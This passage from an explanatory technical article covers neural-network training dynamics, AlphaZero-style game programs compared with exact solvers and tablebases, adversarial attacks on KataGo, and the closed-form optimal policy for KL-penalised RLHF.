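According to their fits, the best number of epochs falls by a factor of 2.1 for every tenfold increase in model size, and by a factor of 1.4 for every tenfold increase in corpus size. A larger corpus still supports training on more tokens in total. Fourteen passes over 10 million tokens is 140 million tokens of training, while nine passes over 100 million is 900 million.

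Larger models generally reached a slightly lower held-out loss despite stopping sooner, but the extra size did little to make up for a shortage of text. Ten times as many parameters reduced the gap between the best loss and a fitted floor of 1.25 nats per token by about 5 per cent, compared with about 32 per cent for ten times as much text.

Training several models lowers the loss more. Yang and colleagues trained copies from different random starting weights and averaged their logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. With the same nominal training compute, four 85-million-parameter models together had a loss 0.16 nats per token lower than one model of twice the width. This means they gave the correct token a probability about 17 per cent higher, on geometric average. Across six model configurations, groups of four had a loss 0.12 to 0.20 nats lower than the corresponding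 larger single models.

To explain this, Yang and colleagues analysed a simplified model that learns only the last layer of a random network. For squared error, the loss of the averaged prediction of $E$ models splits into two parts:

$$\text{loss} = C_{\text{cross}} + \frac{C_{\text{self}} - C_{\text{cross}}}{E}$$

$C_{\text{self}}$ is the expected squared error of one model, and $C_{\text{cross}}$ is the expected product of two models' errors on the same input. $C_{\text{cross}}$ measures the error that the models share, including what they all pick up from the same limited data. The remaining error, $C_{\text{self}} - C_{\text{cross}}$, comes from differences between the models, and averaging $E$ models divides it by $E$. When the number of weights equals the number of examples and the targets have no noise, only this remaining error keeps growing late in training, so further training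 can improve the average even when it makes each model worse.

The language models behaved similarly. On a corpus of 20 million tokens, the part of the loss that averaging removes was nearly constant for the first 1,000 updates, then grew about tenfold by epoch 40. Averaging also delayed the best stopping point by a factor of about 1.45 for four models.

Two features of the design probably favour the ensembles. The compute comparison counts all 40 epochs for every model, although the largest single models reach their best loss in a small fraction of that time. The runs also used no weight decay, so early stopping was the main protection against overfitting, and well-chosen weight decay might have removed some of the error that averaging removed. Each configuration in the size comparisons had only one run, so small differences between neighbouring sizes mean little.

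### A flat curve that a smaller step doesn't cure

In all of these examples, the loss was still changing when training ended. But Zhang and colleagues studied large networks whose loss had gone flat while the weights kept moving, and they tested several ordinary explanations for this.

Their first experiment trained ResNet-101, an image classifier, on ImageNet. The standard schedule cuts the learning rate by a factor of ten every 30 epochs. Within each 30-epoch stretch, the loss levelled off while the size of the gradient stayed roughly the same. To test whether the steps were too large or the run too short, they also trained with constant learning rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 for 90 epochs, and with 0.01 for 300 epochs. The gradient didn't vanish in any of these runs, and the longest one made no clear progress after about epoch 50.

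ResNet also uses a function whose slope jumps at a sharp corner, which might have kept the weights jittering. But the effect was even stronger in Transformer-XL, a language model that they treat as free of such corners. They also checked that the large gradients were not a measurement error.

They then proved that the loss, averaged over a long enough stretch of training, can stop changing even if the weights keep moving. The proof doesn't establish what value the average settles at, and it could be far above the minimum.

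### How noise holds the loss up

Part of the reason is the noise in slopes estimated from small batches. Go back to the two-weight loss, and add random noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to the slope in the steep direction. Every step pulls $w_1$ toward zero and also knocks it about. When the two effects balance, the average loss from this direction is

$$\frac{\eta\,\sigma^2}{2(2-\eta h)} \approx \frac{\eta\,\sigma^2}{4}$$

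which is nearly proportional to the step size $\eta$. For $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\eta = 0.1$, it comes to 0.026. After 1,000 steps the second weight contributes only 0.0004. Over the next 1,000 steps the second weight covers almost another tenth of its way, but this lowers the loss by just 0.00007, which nobody would notice on top of the noise. The curve looks flat although one of the weights is making steady progress.

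Suppose an engineer cuts the step size to 0.01 after step 1,000. Within 250 steps the average loss falls from about 0.027 to 0.003, almost entirely because the jitter dies down in the first weight, which lies in the steep direction and was already hovering around its best value. The second weight moves by only 0.2 per cent of its original distance in that time.

Language-model developers see the same late drop. Most schedules lower the learning rate gradually, and developers must choose the length of the run in advance. The warmup-stable-decay schedule raises the rate over a short warmup, holds it constant for most of the run, and then cuts it quickly. The loss stays relatively high while the rate is constant and drops sharply during the cut, often finishing below the loss from a gradual schedule.

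Wen and colleagues compare the loss to a steep valley with a river at the bottom. High learning rates make the weights bounce between the hillsides but also move them downstream faster. They prove that the extra loss from bouncing is proportional to the learning rate and that progress along the river is proportional to the sum of the learning rates over all steps. The proof assumes a straight river and no noise along it, much like the two-weight example.

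They tested the valley picture on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. Starting from a checkpoint at 20 billion tokens, they trained to 25 billion tokens twice, once at a constant learning rate and once with the rate decaying. They then measured the loss at points on the straight line from the 20-billion-token checkpoint to each of the two later ones. The loss dipped in the middle of the line to the constant-rate checkpoint, as it would between opposite sides of a valley, and fell smoothly along the line to the decayed checkpoint.

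Kaplan and colleagues relied on mid-schedule losses for their 2020 scaling law, and a short learning-rate decay would probably have lowered those losses. Wen and colleagues found that a decay lasting about 10 per cent of the run was enough to lower the loss in models of up to 1.2 billion parameters.

A model may also learn different things in each phase. Wen and colleagues built a toy language in which each city has its own distribution of residents' names, and proved that the total curvature for a city at the optimum is $1-\sum_j P_j^2$, where $P_j$ is the probability of name $j$. This is about 0.02 for a city where 99 per cent of people share one name and the rest share another, and 0.9 for a city with ten equally common names. Near-certain facts therefore lie in flat directions, where progress is slow and needs large steps. The probabilities of uncertain continuations lie in steep directions,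 and only small steps can set them accurately. If real text works similarly, a checkpoint taken before the decay may already contain most of the facts the model will learn, but give poorly adjusted probabilities where several words are plausible.

### Training at the edge of stability

Noise can't be the whole explanation. In a valley of fixed shape, lower learning rates would make the weights bounce less and the gradients smaller. But in Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet runs, lower learning rates went with larger gradients, more noise and higher curvature.

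Ahn, Zhang and Sra (2022), in *Understanding the Unstable Convergence of Gradient Descent*, examine a cause that does not involve noise. Gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ is stable only where the curvature is below $2/\eta$. In the earlier one-weight example, the weight never settled at the better minimum because the curvature there is 72, and the limit for a learning rate of 0.03 is about 67. Ahn and colleagues prove, under mild conditions, that from almost any starting point gradient descent cannot settle at a stationary point where the curvature in at least one direction exceeds $2/\eta$.

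On a quadratic loss, exceeding the limit makes the weights grow without bound. In a neural network they often stay in a bounded region, because the loss rises more slowly away from the bottom of the valley than a quadratic would. Ahn and colleagues trained small networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, computing the gradient over all the images at every step. With a step size of 2/30, the loss went up and down but fell in the long run. The same network without its nonlinear functions diverged.

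According to Ahn and colleagues, the name "edge of stability" for this comes from a 2021 paper by Cohen and others. In that paper's experiments, curvature tended to rise during training until it reached about $2/\eta$ and then hovered there or slightly above. A smaller step size raises this limit, so training can move into sharper valleys. This is consistent with the higher curvature that Zhang and colleagues saw at lower learning rates.

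Some networks have no useful stationary point to reach. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through them, so doubling certain weights leaves the output unchanged. The prediction loss therefore has no slope along the overall size of those weights, and it cannot cancel weight decay, which pulls them toward zero. Ahn and colleagues conclude that the combined loss has no stationary point unless those weights are all zero.

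In such networks, the size of the weights also affects the step. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (2025) explains that the direction of the weights changes at an effective learning rate of $\eta/\|w\|^2$, so halving the weights quadruples the rate. The paper also describes earlier experiments that held the total size of the weights fixed. The weights converged, wandered chaotically or diverged depending on the effective rate, so the engineer's choices partly determine whether they come to rest.

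The point where the weights settle, or the region where they keep moving, need not be centred on a minimum of the loss either. Chaudhari and Soatto, in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, prove that stochastic gradient descent minimises an average of a function that in general differs from the loss used to compute its gradients. They also find that its most likely paths resemble closed loops. A prediction based on the optimum of the stated loss could therefore fail even when training has fully settled.

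### Runs that stopped because of a setting

Training programs often treat a model as converged, and stop, once its held-out loss hasn't improved for a set number of steps, called the patience. In *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope*, Ivgi, Carmon and Berant (2022) found that the patience they had set was too short.

Ivgi and colleagues trained language models with between about 12,000 and 85 million parameters, and stopped each one after 1,500 updates without improvement. Most of the losses fell on a straight line when plotted against model size on logarithmic scales, but a few models had stopped above the line. With a longer limit, these models improved considerably and ended up on the line. For the largest model, a version of BERT-Base, they raised the limit to 7,500 updates. Its loss stalled many times for long enough that the original limit would have ended the run. It still finished slightly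 above the line, and they suspected that it needed more training.

A decaying learning rate can be similarly misleading. As the rate approaches zero, the weights can hardly move, so the loss levels off however far it is from the minimum. Ivgi and colleagues point out that many papers report training "until convergence" without giving the rule they used. Comparing a run with the trend from other model sizes, as they did, is a better test than checking whether its own curve is flat, but it requires several extra runs and a regular trend.

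Their results also complicate the choice of what to monitor. In classification, held-out loss can rise while accuracy is still improving, because the loss on a single confidently wrong answer has no upper limit. If the probability a model assigns to the right answer falls from one in a hundred to one in a million, the loss on that example rises from 4.6 to 13.8. Over 100 examples, this alone raises the average loss by 0.09, even though the model made no new mistake. Ivgi and colleagues therefore fine-tuned their models for every planned epoch, then chose the checkpoint with the best score on the task.

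### What moving weights mean for behaviour

Weights can move without changing the function at all, but they can also change individual answers without changing the overall score. *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* tracked four runs of VGG16, another image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with a constant learning rate. The second-layer weights took very different paths in the four runs. Test accuracy kept fluctuating but settled into the same range in all of them.

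This is good evidence that a score averaged over many checkpoints can be predictable when the weights are not, but much weaker evidence that any particular answer is predictable. Zhang and colleagues cite work on image classifiers whose accuracy was fairly stable while their predictions for individual images varied a great deal. If two checkpoints each classify 80 per cent of images correctly, there could still be as many as 40 per cent that only one of them gets right.

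A prediction that assumes optimality may therefore hold for an average, such as the overall error rate, even while the model's weights are still moving. It is less reliable for one rare decision, which may change between checkpoints. Lowering the learning rate to zero would stop the changes, but *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* warns that a rate that vanishes quickly can force the weights to stop at an arbitrary point, regardless of the loss there.

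## Game-playing networks compared with perfect play

A network's average score can stop changing while some of its individual decisions are still wrong, and in most tasks nobody knows which ones. In a solved game, however, a program called a solver can work out who wins from any position if neither player makes a mistake. Researchers can then check each of the network's moves and count how many a perfect player could have made.

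The optimum here is the best any policy could do. A perfect player never turns a forced win into a draw, or a draw into a loss. Superhuman play is a much lower standard, because it only means beating the best human players.

### The AlphaZero loop

Most of the evidence comes from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learns a game from its rules alone, and from programs with the same design. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a loop of four steps:

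1. The network takes a position $s$ and outputs a probability $P(s,a)$ for each move $a$, along with a value $v$, its estimate of the final result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.
2. A tree search looks ahead. It runs several hundred simulations, each of which follows a line of moves to a position that isn't in the tree yet, gets the network's value for it, and passes that value back to every move on the line.
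3. The program plays a whole game against itself, choosing each move in proportion to how often the search visited it.
4. Training adjusts the network to match the search and the result, and later games use the adjusted network.

At each position in the tree, a simulation follows the move with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

$Q$ is the average value found so far after that move, $N$ is the number of visits, and $c$ is a constant. The second term favours moves with a high probability but few visits. It shrinks as visits add up, so the search can correct for a bad initial probability if the values further down the tree are accurate.

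If $\pi(a)$ is the share of visits that went to move $a$ and $z$ is the result of the game, training lowers the loss

$$(z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\log P(s,a) + \lambda\|w\|^2$$

The first term pulls the predicted value toward the game's actual result, the second pulls the network's probabilities toward those of the search, and the third is weight decay. Because the search looks ahead, its probabilities are usually better than the network's. Once the network learns to imitate them, the next search starts from better guesses.

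The targets in this loss, $\pi$ and $z$, come from the network's own games and change as it learns, whereas a language model's loss has a fixed target. The loss can therefore stay flat while the play improves, or fall because the network has learned to predict its own bad games.

AlphaZero trained on chess for 700,000 steps and 44 million games. It then won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess engine at the time, and drew the rest. Nobody knows how far this was from perfect play, because chess is unsolved. *Diversifying AI* (2023) points out that the top engines still get stronger every season, so they may be far from perfect.

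### Connect Four and Chomp, move by move

In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained AlphaZero networks on two games that have exact solvers. In Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid of seven columns and six rows and try to line up four. The first player can force a win by starting in the centre column, but against the best defence the win comes only with the 41st of the 42 discs.

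In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular grid and removing it and everything below and to its right. Whoever has to take the poisoned top-left corner loses. The solver gives each position a Grundy number, which is the smallest whole number, starting from 0, that no position one move away has. When only the poisoned square is left, there is no safe move, so the number is 0. With one more square on the board, a player can take it and leave a 0, so the number is 1. The player to move is losing exactly when the number is 0, and a winning move is any move that leaves the opponent a 0.

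For each game and board, Kong and colleagues trained three networks and recorded 60 games of self-play. They also tested the networks on a few dozen positions reached by random moves. In a second set of runs, they added the solver's best moves as an extra training target for the network's probabilities and left the search and self-play unchanged.

| Game | Training | Moves matching the solver | Games without a mistake | Sampled positions matching |
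|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | Plain | 78.5% | 0 of 60 | 58.9% |
| Connect Four | With solver labels | 84.9% | 0 of 60 | 76.8% |
| Chomp, 9×10 | Plain | 60.9% | 0 of 60 | 50.0% |
| Chomp, 9×10 | With solver labels | 94.8% | 34 of 60 | 100% |
| Chomp, 10×11 | Plain | 47.4% | 0 of 60 | 40.0% |
| Chomp, 10×11 | With solver labels | 100% | 60 of 60 | 82.9% |

On square Chomp boards, 9×9 and 10×10, the plain networks made the right move on every winning turn of the recorded games. Square boards have a simple winning strategy that the rectangular boards lack. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the poisoned corner, which leaves an L made of one row and one column of equal length, and then copies each of the opponent's moves on the other arm. Both recorded games follow this strategy exactly, so almost all their positions are L-shaped, and they are weak evidence of how the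 networks would play from other positions.

In the table's 10×11 result with solver labels, the networks played 60 perfect games from the normal start but missed the winning move in 6 of 35 sampled positions. Kong and colleagues suggest that a player who never errs from the start may never reach such positions, and so may be brittle there. With only 35 positions, the true rate of finding the winning move could be from about 67 to 92 per cent, but it is unlikely to be 100.

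They also tried showing the network the last three boards instead of one, which had been proposed for Nim. Nim and Chomp are both impartial games, meaning that both players have the same moves available, but the change didn't help in Chomp. *Impartial Games* (2022) had argued that such games are hard for AlphaZero-style learning. It also found a related problem in chess, where the program Leela Chess Zero struggled to find winning moves that depended on parity.

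### How much of the gap is real

The Connect Four solver's score depends on both the result and how quickly it comes, with quicker wins and slower losses scoring higher. Kong and colleagues counted only the best-scoring moves as correct, so a move that won more slowly than necessary counted as a mistake.

In the one plain Connect Four game printed in full, eight of the 39 moves differ from the solver's choice. Five of those change the result, including the first move, which turns a won game into a lost one. Of the other three, one wins more slowly and two lose sooner. If only changes of result counted as mistakes, 87 per cent of the moves in this game would be correct instead of 79 per cent. The overall 78.5 per cent is therefore a lower bound on the share of moves that keep the result. The Chomp scores don't have this problem, because any winning move counts as correct.

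Late moves also inflate the full-game figure, because few columns in Connect Four are still open by then and a correct move is easier to find. The printed game ends with 17 correct moves in a row. The sampled positions avoid this problem, but there are only 56 of them, so the 58.9 per cent figure has a margin of error of about 12 points.

The networks had very little training. Each Connect Four network learned from 14,000 games (20 rounds of 700), and each Chomp network from 7,000. In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) trained AlphaZero on 7.5 million games of Connect Four, more than 500 times as many. They report that it reached an optimal strategy, but they judged this by the results of its games and did not check each move. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes earlier experiments in which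 strength at Connect Four rose with the logarithm of training computation.

Kong and colleagues suspect that the learning signal is too weak for exact play because mistakes by both sides corrupt the results the network learns from. In the plain Connect Four games, the player to move won from 117 of the 814 positions that the solver scored as lost. When this happens in training, the network learns to value a lost position as a win. But such wins were slightly more common in the runs with solver labels, which played better, so corrupted results can't be the whole explanation.

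Kong and colleagues tested only the final checkpoint of each run, so they can't say whether accuracy was still rising when training stopped. The flat, jittery loss curves don't settle this either, because the training target kept changing. The study shows that 14,000 games of plain self-play are too few for perfect Connect Four and that solver labels help with the same number of games, but not that more self-play would fail. Kong and colleagues also call the plain networks strong, but they report no matches against other players, so that is unclear too.

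### Chess endgames

Chess as a whole is unsolved, but endgame tablebases list the result with perfect play of every position with up to seven pieces. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that reproduces AlphaZero's method for chess, has been trained extensively. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) compared it with the tablebases in six four-piece endgames, using every position where a mistake was possible. They counted a move as a mistake only if it changed the result. They tested a weak network from early in training and a strong one, each with and without a search of 400 simulations. The table adds up their counts.

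| Player | Mistakes in 20.6 million positions | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Weak network alone | 2,061,880 | 10.0% |
| Weak network with search | 171,936 | 0.83% |
| Strong network alone | 47,581 | 0.23% |
| Strong network with search | 714 | 0.0035% |

Training cut the network's mistakes by a factor of 43. Search cut the strong network's mistakes by a factor of 67 but the weak network's by only 12, so training and search reinforce each other. In the three-piece endgames, the strong network with search made no mistakes.

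Search can also temporarily lead to a worse choice of move. In one position, the network's most probable move won, but the search selected a drawing move because the network had overvalued the position after it. The search returned to the winning move only after about 2,700 simulations. In another position, both the network and the search selected a drawing move, and the search needed about 12,000 simulations to find a win.

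Haque and colleagues found that the network made more mistakes at depths with few positions, where depth is the number of moves to mate under best play. In the queen against rook ending, only 3.4 per cent of the positions were draws, and the strong network alone got 2.0 per cent of these wrong, compared with 0.15 per cent of the wins. This suggests that the network learns rare kinds of position less well, but Haque and colleagues counted positions in the tablebase, not in Leela's training games, and rare positions may simply be harder.

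*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023), a follow-up by the same group, found mixed evidence on this point. It tested a different Leela network and Stockfish, which by then also had a neural network. Without search, both did far worse on draws than on wins in queen against rook, where draws are rare. Draws are also rarer than wins in queen against bishop, but there Leela made fewer mistakes on the draws than on the wins.

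### The price of perfect Hex

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much computation it would take to remove mistakes in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 checkpoints, and had them play each other.

Jones used Elo ratings, in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often the higher-rated player wins. The program MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so Jones set its rating to zero. A network's rating then measures how far its game results fall short of perfect play.

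Between random play and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training computation raised the best rating achieved by about 500 Elo, enough for the stronger network to win roughly 95 per cent of games against the weaker one. Each step up in board size multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by 7, so if the trend continued, an 11×11 board would need about 50 times as much as a 9×9 one. On 9×9, the best networks matched MoHex, and the fastest run took about three hours on one graphics card.

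Search could partly replace training. On the 9×9 board, ten times as much training reduced the search needed for the same rating by a factor of about 15. However, each network levelled off at some rating, so the steady trend depends on using larger networks as the budget grows.

*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found that, for Connect Four and Pentago, the best use of a fixed compute budget is to stop training long before performance converges. The same advice applies to language-model pretraining. AlphaZero's training curves have long tails with little improvement. If the paper's scaling laws also held for chess, shogi and Go, networks up to 100 times larger than AlphaZero's could have reached a higher rating in the same training time, but those games are different enough that the laws may not hold.

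A network can match a perfect opponent in Hex without playing perfectly from every position. Jones tested complete games against one opponent, so a network could be wrong about thousands of positions that those games never reached. Elo ratings also rely on the assumption that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C, and this assumption can fail badly.

### Right moves, wrong evaluations

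Tic-Tac-Toe is small enough to check every legal position. Grupen and colleagues trained AlphaZero until it played optimally against a perfect opponent, then compared its value estimates with the true results. In about 4 per cent of positions the squared error was above 3, so the network confidently predicted a loss in a won position or the reverse. The errors were largest in positions that training had visited rarely or never. Where the network had to generalise, its average squared error was 1.44, whereas predicting a draw every time would have given a squared error of at most 1.

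The network could still play perfectly because the search usually compensates for a bad value estimate, and because good play seldom leads to positions where that estimate is wrong. In some of these positions, the network's most probable move was a winning one even though its value estimate predicted defeat. The loss function trains both the move probabilities and the value estimate but has no term that makes them agree.

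In Connect Four, Grupen and colleagues made trained networks play the move the search rated least likely, so that games would reach unfamiliar positions. In 100,000 games, they collected more than 50,000 different endgame positions with a squared error above 1.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

An opponent can also steer a game into such positions. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which also learns by self-play. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacking program gets KataGo to form a ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it, while KataGo plays on as if the ring were safe.

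To find the attack, the researchers trained a second program against a frozen copy of KataGo. The program could use KataGo's network to predict its replies. It won 97 per cent of games against a 2022 version of KataGo that searched 4,096 positions per move, far more than KataGo needs to play at a superhuman level. The attack could still win when KataGo searched up to ten million positions per move. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned to carry it out without a computer. Yet amateurs can easily beat the attacking program, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats the best humans in normal play.

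KataGo's developer began starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08 per cent, from positions with such rings. This stopped the original attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new attackers against the repaired versions. One used a bigger ring and won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. Another, trained with 6 per cent as much computation as KataGo, used an unrelated trick that leads KataGo to give away two stones for nothing. It won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 version, which searched fewer positions per move.

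Tseng and colleagues tried a more thorough defence, alternately training an attacker and retraining KataGo over nine rounds. During retraining, KataGo played 18 per cent of its games against the latest attacker. The final version beat all the earlier attackers, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent as much computation, beat it in 81 per cent of games using a different ring. The rings look much alike to a person, who can defend against them in the same way.

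They then replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which also lost to ring attacks. That leaves self-play as a likely cause. A program that only plays itself faces an opponent with the same weaknesses, so training rewards neither side for building rings or learning to defend them. This is another case of unexplored behaviour, but here an opponent can find the positions that training missed.

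### More computation or different positions

The mistakes in Hex and in chess endgames mostly shrink with more computation, and the errors in the small Connect Four runs probably would too. A variant of the Tic-Tac-Toe experiment is the clearest test of the mistakes on rarely visited positions. Grupen and colleagues kept the AlphaZero algorithm the same but started each training game from a random position, so that it visited every position many times. The large value errors almost disappeared.

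Go has far too many positions for this, and additional ordinary self-play mostly produces more of the positions that the network already handles well. Searching further lowers the attackers' win rates against KataGo, but it removes the weakness slowly. Adding examples of a known weakness is not enough either, because the network may learn those examples without learning the general rule.

Predictions based on perfect play are therefore more reliable for the overall result of ordinary games than for a particular position, and least reliable for positions chosen because the program gets them wrong.

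## Training on a learned reward, where the optimum has a formula

One common way of training language models has an optimum given by a one-line formula, whereas finding perfect play in Connect Four or a chess endgame takes a solver. In simple cases, we can use the formula to calculate what a perfectly trained model would do and compare it with a run that stops early.

The method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It starts from a pretrained model that developers have fine-tuned on good example answers. This model is the reference policy. People look at pairs of answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer $y$ a score $r(y)$, so that the probability of people preferring answer A to answer B is

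$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

An answer that scores 1 point higher than another should win 73 per cent of their comparisons.

Finally, reinforcement learning trains the policy $\pi$ to produce answers with high scores. Because the reward model is only an imperfect copy of people's preferences, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - b\,D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

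$D$ is the KL divergence, and $b$ sets the strength of the penalty. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this penalty as the most popular safeguard against over-optimising the reward model, used in most RLHF programs as of 2026. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the score usually comes at the end of the answer, while the penalty applies to each token.

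### Deriving the optimum

Take one prompt, and suppose the policy can give its answers any probabilities that add up to 1. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't raise $J$, so the derivative of $J$ must be the same for every answer:

$$r(y) - b\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - b = \text{constant}$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/b}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/b}$$

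The optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r(y)/b}$, and $Z$ rescales the results to sum to 1. *EXACT* (2026) gives the same derivation and notes that this optimum is unique because $J$ is strictly concave in the probabilities.

Putting the formula back into $J$ gives a simple expression for the gap:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = b\,D(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

*Preference learning made easy* (2025) states the same fact as an equivalence between maximising $J$ and minimising the KL divergence to $\pi^*$. A policy that scores close to the optimum on the penalised objective therefore also behaves much like the optimal policy, which is not guaranteed when the objective is reward alone. For example, if $b$ is 0.1, a policy whose objective is within 0.01 of the best value has a KL divergence of at most 0.1 nats to the optimal policy.

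This is the best any policy could do, but a particular network may not be able to represent it. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) therefore describes training as a search for the closest policy the network can represent.

Suppose the reference policy gives a good answer with probability 0.001, the reward model scores it 1 point above every other answer, and $b$ is 0.1. The formula multiplies the good answer's probability by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. This gives it a weight of 22.0, compared with 0.999 for all the other answers combined, so its optimal probability is about 96 per cent. The optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference is about 6.4 nats. With $b=0.2$, the multiplier is only 148 and the optimal probability is 13 per cent.

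But a training run that draws 1,000 answers to this prompt has a 37 per cent chance of never sampling the good one. All its answers then get the same score, so the policy stays at the reference, where $J$ is 0.001 instead of the optimal 0.314. In a real network, training on similar prompts might make the good answer more likely, because all prompts share the same weights.

### Stopping early as a stronger penalty

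Now drop the penalty and train on the reward alone, using natural policy gradient. This method measures the length of a step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities, instead of how much it changes the weights. If each answer has its own adjustable number, a step of size $h$ multiplies the answer's probability by $e^{h\,r(y)}$ and then rescales, a rule that *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) calls exact multiplicative weights. After $t$ steps,

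$$\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{h t\,r(y)}$$

This is exactly the optimal policy for $b = 1/(ht)$. With $h = 0.1$, the good answer has a probability of 13 per cent after 50 steps and 96 per cent after 100. A run that stops after 100 steps hasn't reached the highest possible reward, but it is at the optimum of a more cautious objective, with a penalty of 0.1. (The matching weight penalty in least squares had the same size.)

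Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the equivalence also holds for tasks with many successive decisions, if there are finitely many situations and actions and the training steps are infinitely small. The matching penalty weights the divergence in each situation by how often the policy reaches it. They also proved that after training time $ht$ the reward is at most $D(\pi_{\text{best}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})/(ht)$ below its maximum, where $\pi_{\text{best}}$ is the reward-maximising policy closest to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In the example, this bound is 0.69 after 100 steps, while the actual shortfall is 0.04. They proved a much faster, exponential rate too. In the example, every 10 further steps divide the remaining shortfall by about 2.7.

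Most RLHF runs do include a penalty, and stopping early then has the effect of a larger one. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that under natural gradient, a KL penalty pulls the log-odds of an answer back toward their reference value at rate $b$. It follows that, for small steps, a run stopped at time $ht$ is at the optimum for

$$b_{\text{effective}} = \frac{b}{1-e^{-b\,ht}}$$

With $b = 0.1$ and $h = 0.1$, the effective penalty after 100 steps is 0.158, and the probability of the good answer is only 36 per cent. After 300 steps, that probability is 93 per cent.

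The equivalence is exact only if training can change each answer's probability separately and can calculate the average reward over all possible answers. Language models use the same weights for different answers, and their training estimates the gradient from samples. Training also usually uses other algorithms, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much each update changes the policy. According to *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization*, each update in one version of PPO is approximately a natural gradient step. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls PPO an approximate optimiser of the penalised objective.

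Ordinary gradient steps push up an answer in proportion to its current probability, so rare answers rise very slowly, even without sampling noise. If we treat all the other answers in the example as one alternative, the good answer needs about 5,000 ordinary steps to reach 50 per cent, compared with 69 natural gradient steps. If two good answers have the same score, ordinary steps also favour the one that was already more common. The formula keeps the ratio between their probabilities fixed, so the policy that ordinary steps produce isn't optimal for any value of $b$.

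### How far trained policies move

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, OpenAI, 2022) compared PPO with best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. The KL divergence of best-of-$n$ from the reference policy is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 6 nats for $n = 1{,}000$ and 10 nats for $n = 60{,}000$. Under PPO without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

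The formula gives the same growth. If the scores of reference answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the optimal policy gains $\sigma^2/b$ in average score at a divergence of $\sigma^2/(2b^2)$. With $b=1/(ht)$, the divergence is $\sigma^2(ht)^2/2$.

But PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ to get the same improvement. For any average score, the policy given by the formula has the smallest possible divergence from the reference, so the PPO policies must have differed from it, whatever the value of $b$. The extra divergence could be harmless, since Gao and colleagues point out that it also includes changes unrelated to the reward. Adding an explicit penalty to PPO raised the learned score at a given divergence, which brings the policy closer to the formula in this respect, but the penalty didn't measurably improve the true quality of the answers.

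Directly measuring how far a trained policy is from the optimal policy given by the formula is hard, because $Z$ is a sum over every possible answer. One could estimate $Z$ by averaging $e^{r(y)/b}$ over answers sampled from the reference policy. But in the example, 1,000 samples that miss the good answer would give an estimate of $Z = 1$, and the untrained policy would seem optimal. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, approximated the optimal policy by reweighting 8,192 sampled answers to each prompt, which gives no probability to anything outside the sample. They didn't compare this approximation with a trained policy, and neither did Gao and colleagues.

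Even the measured distance from the reference depends on the estimation method. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes that the simplest estimate is noisy and can be negative, and instead uses half the average squared logarithm of the probability ratio. This estimate is accurate when the two policies are close. Applied to whole answers in the example, it would give 22.7 nats for the optimal policy, whose true divergence is 6.4.

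### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

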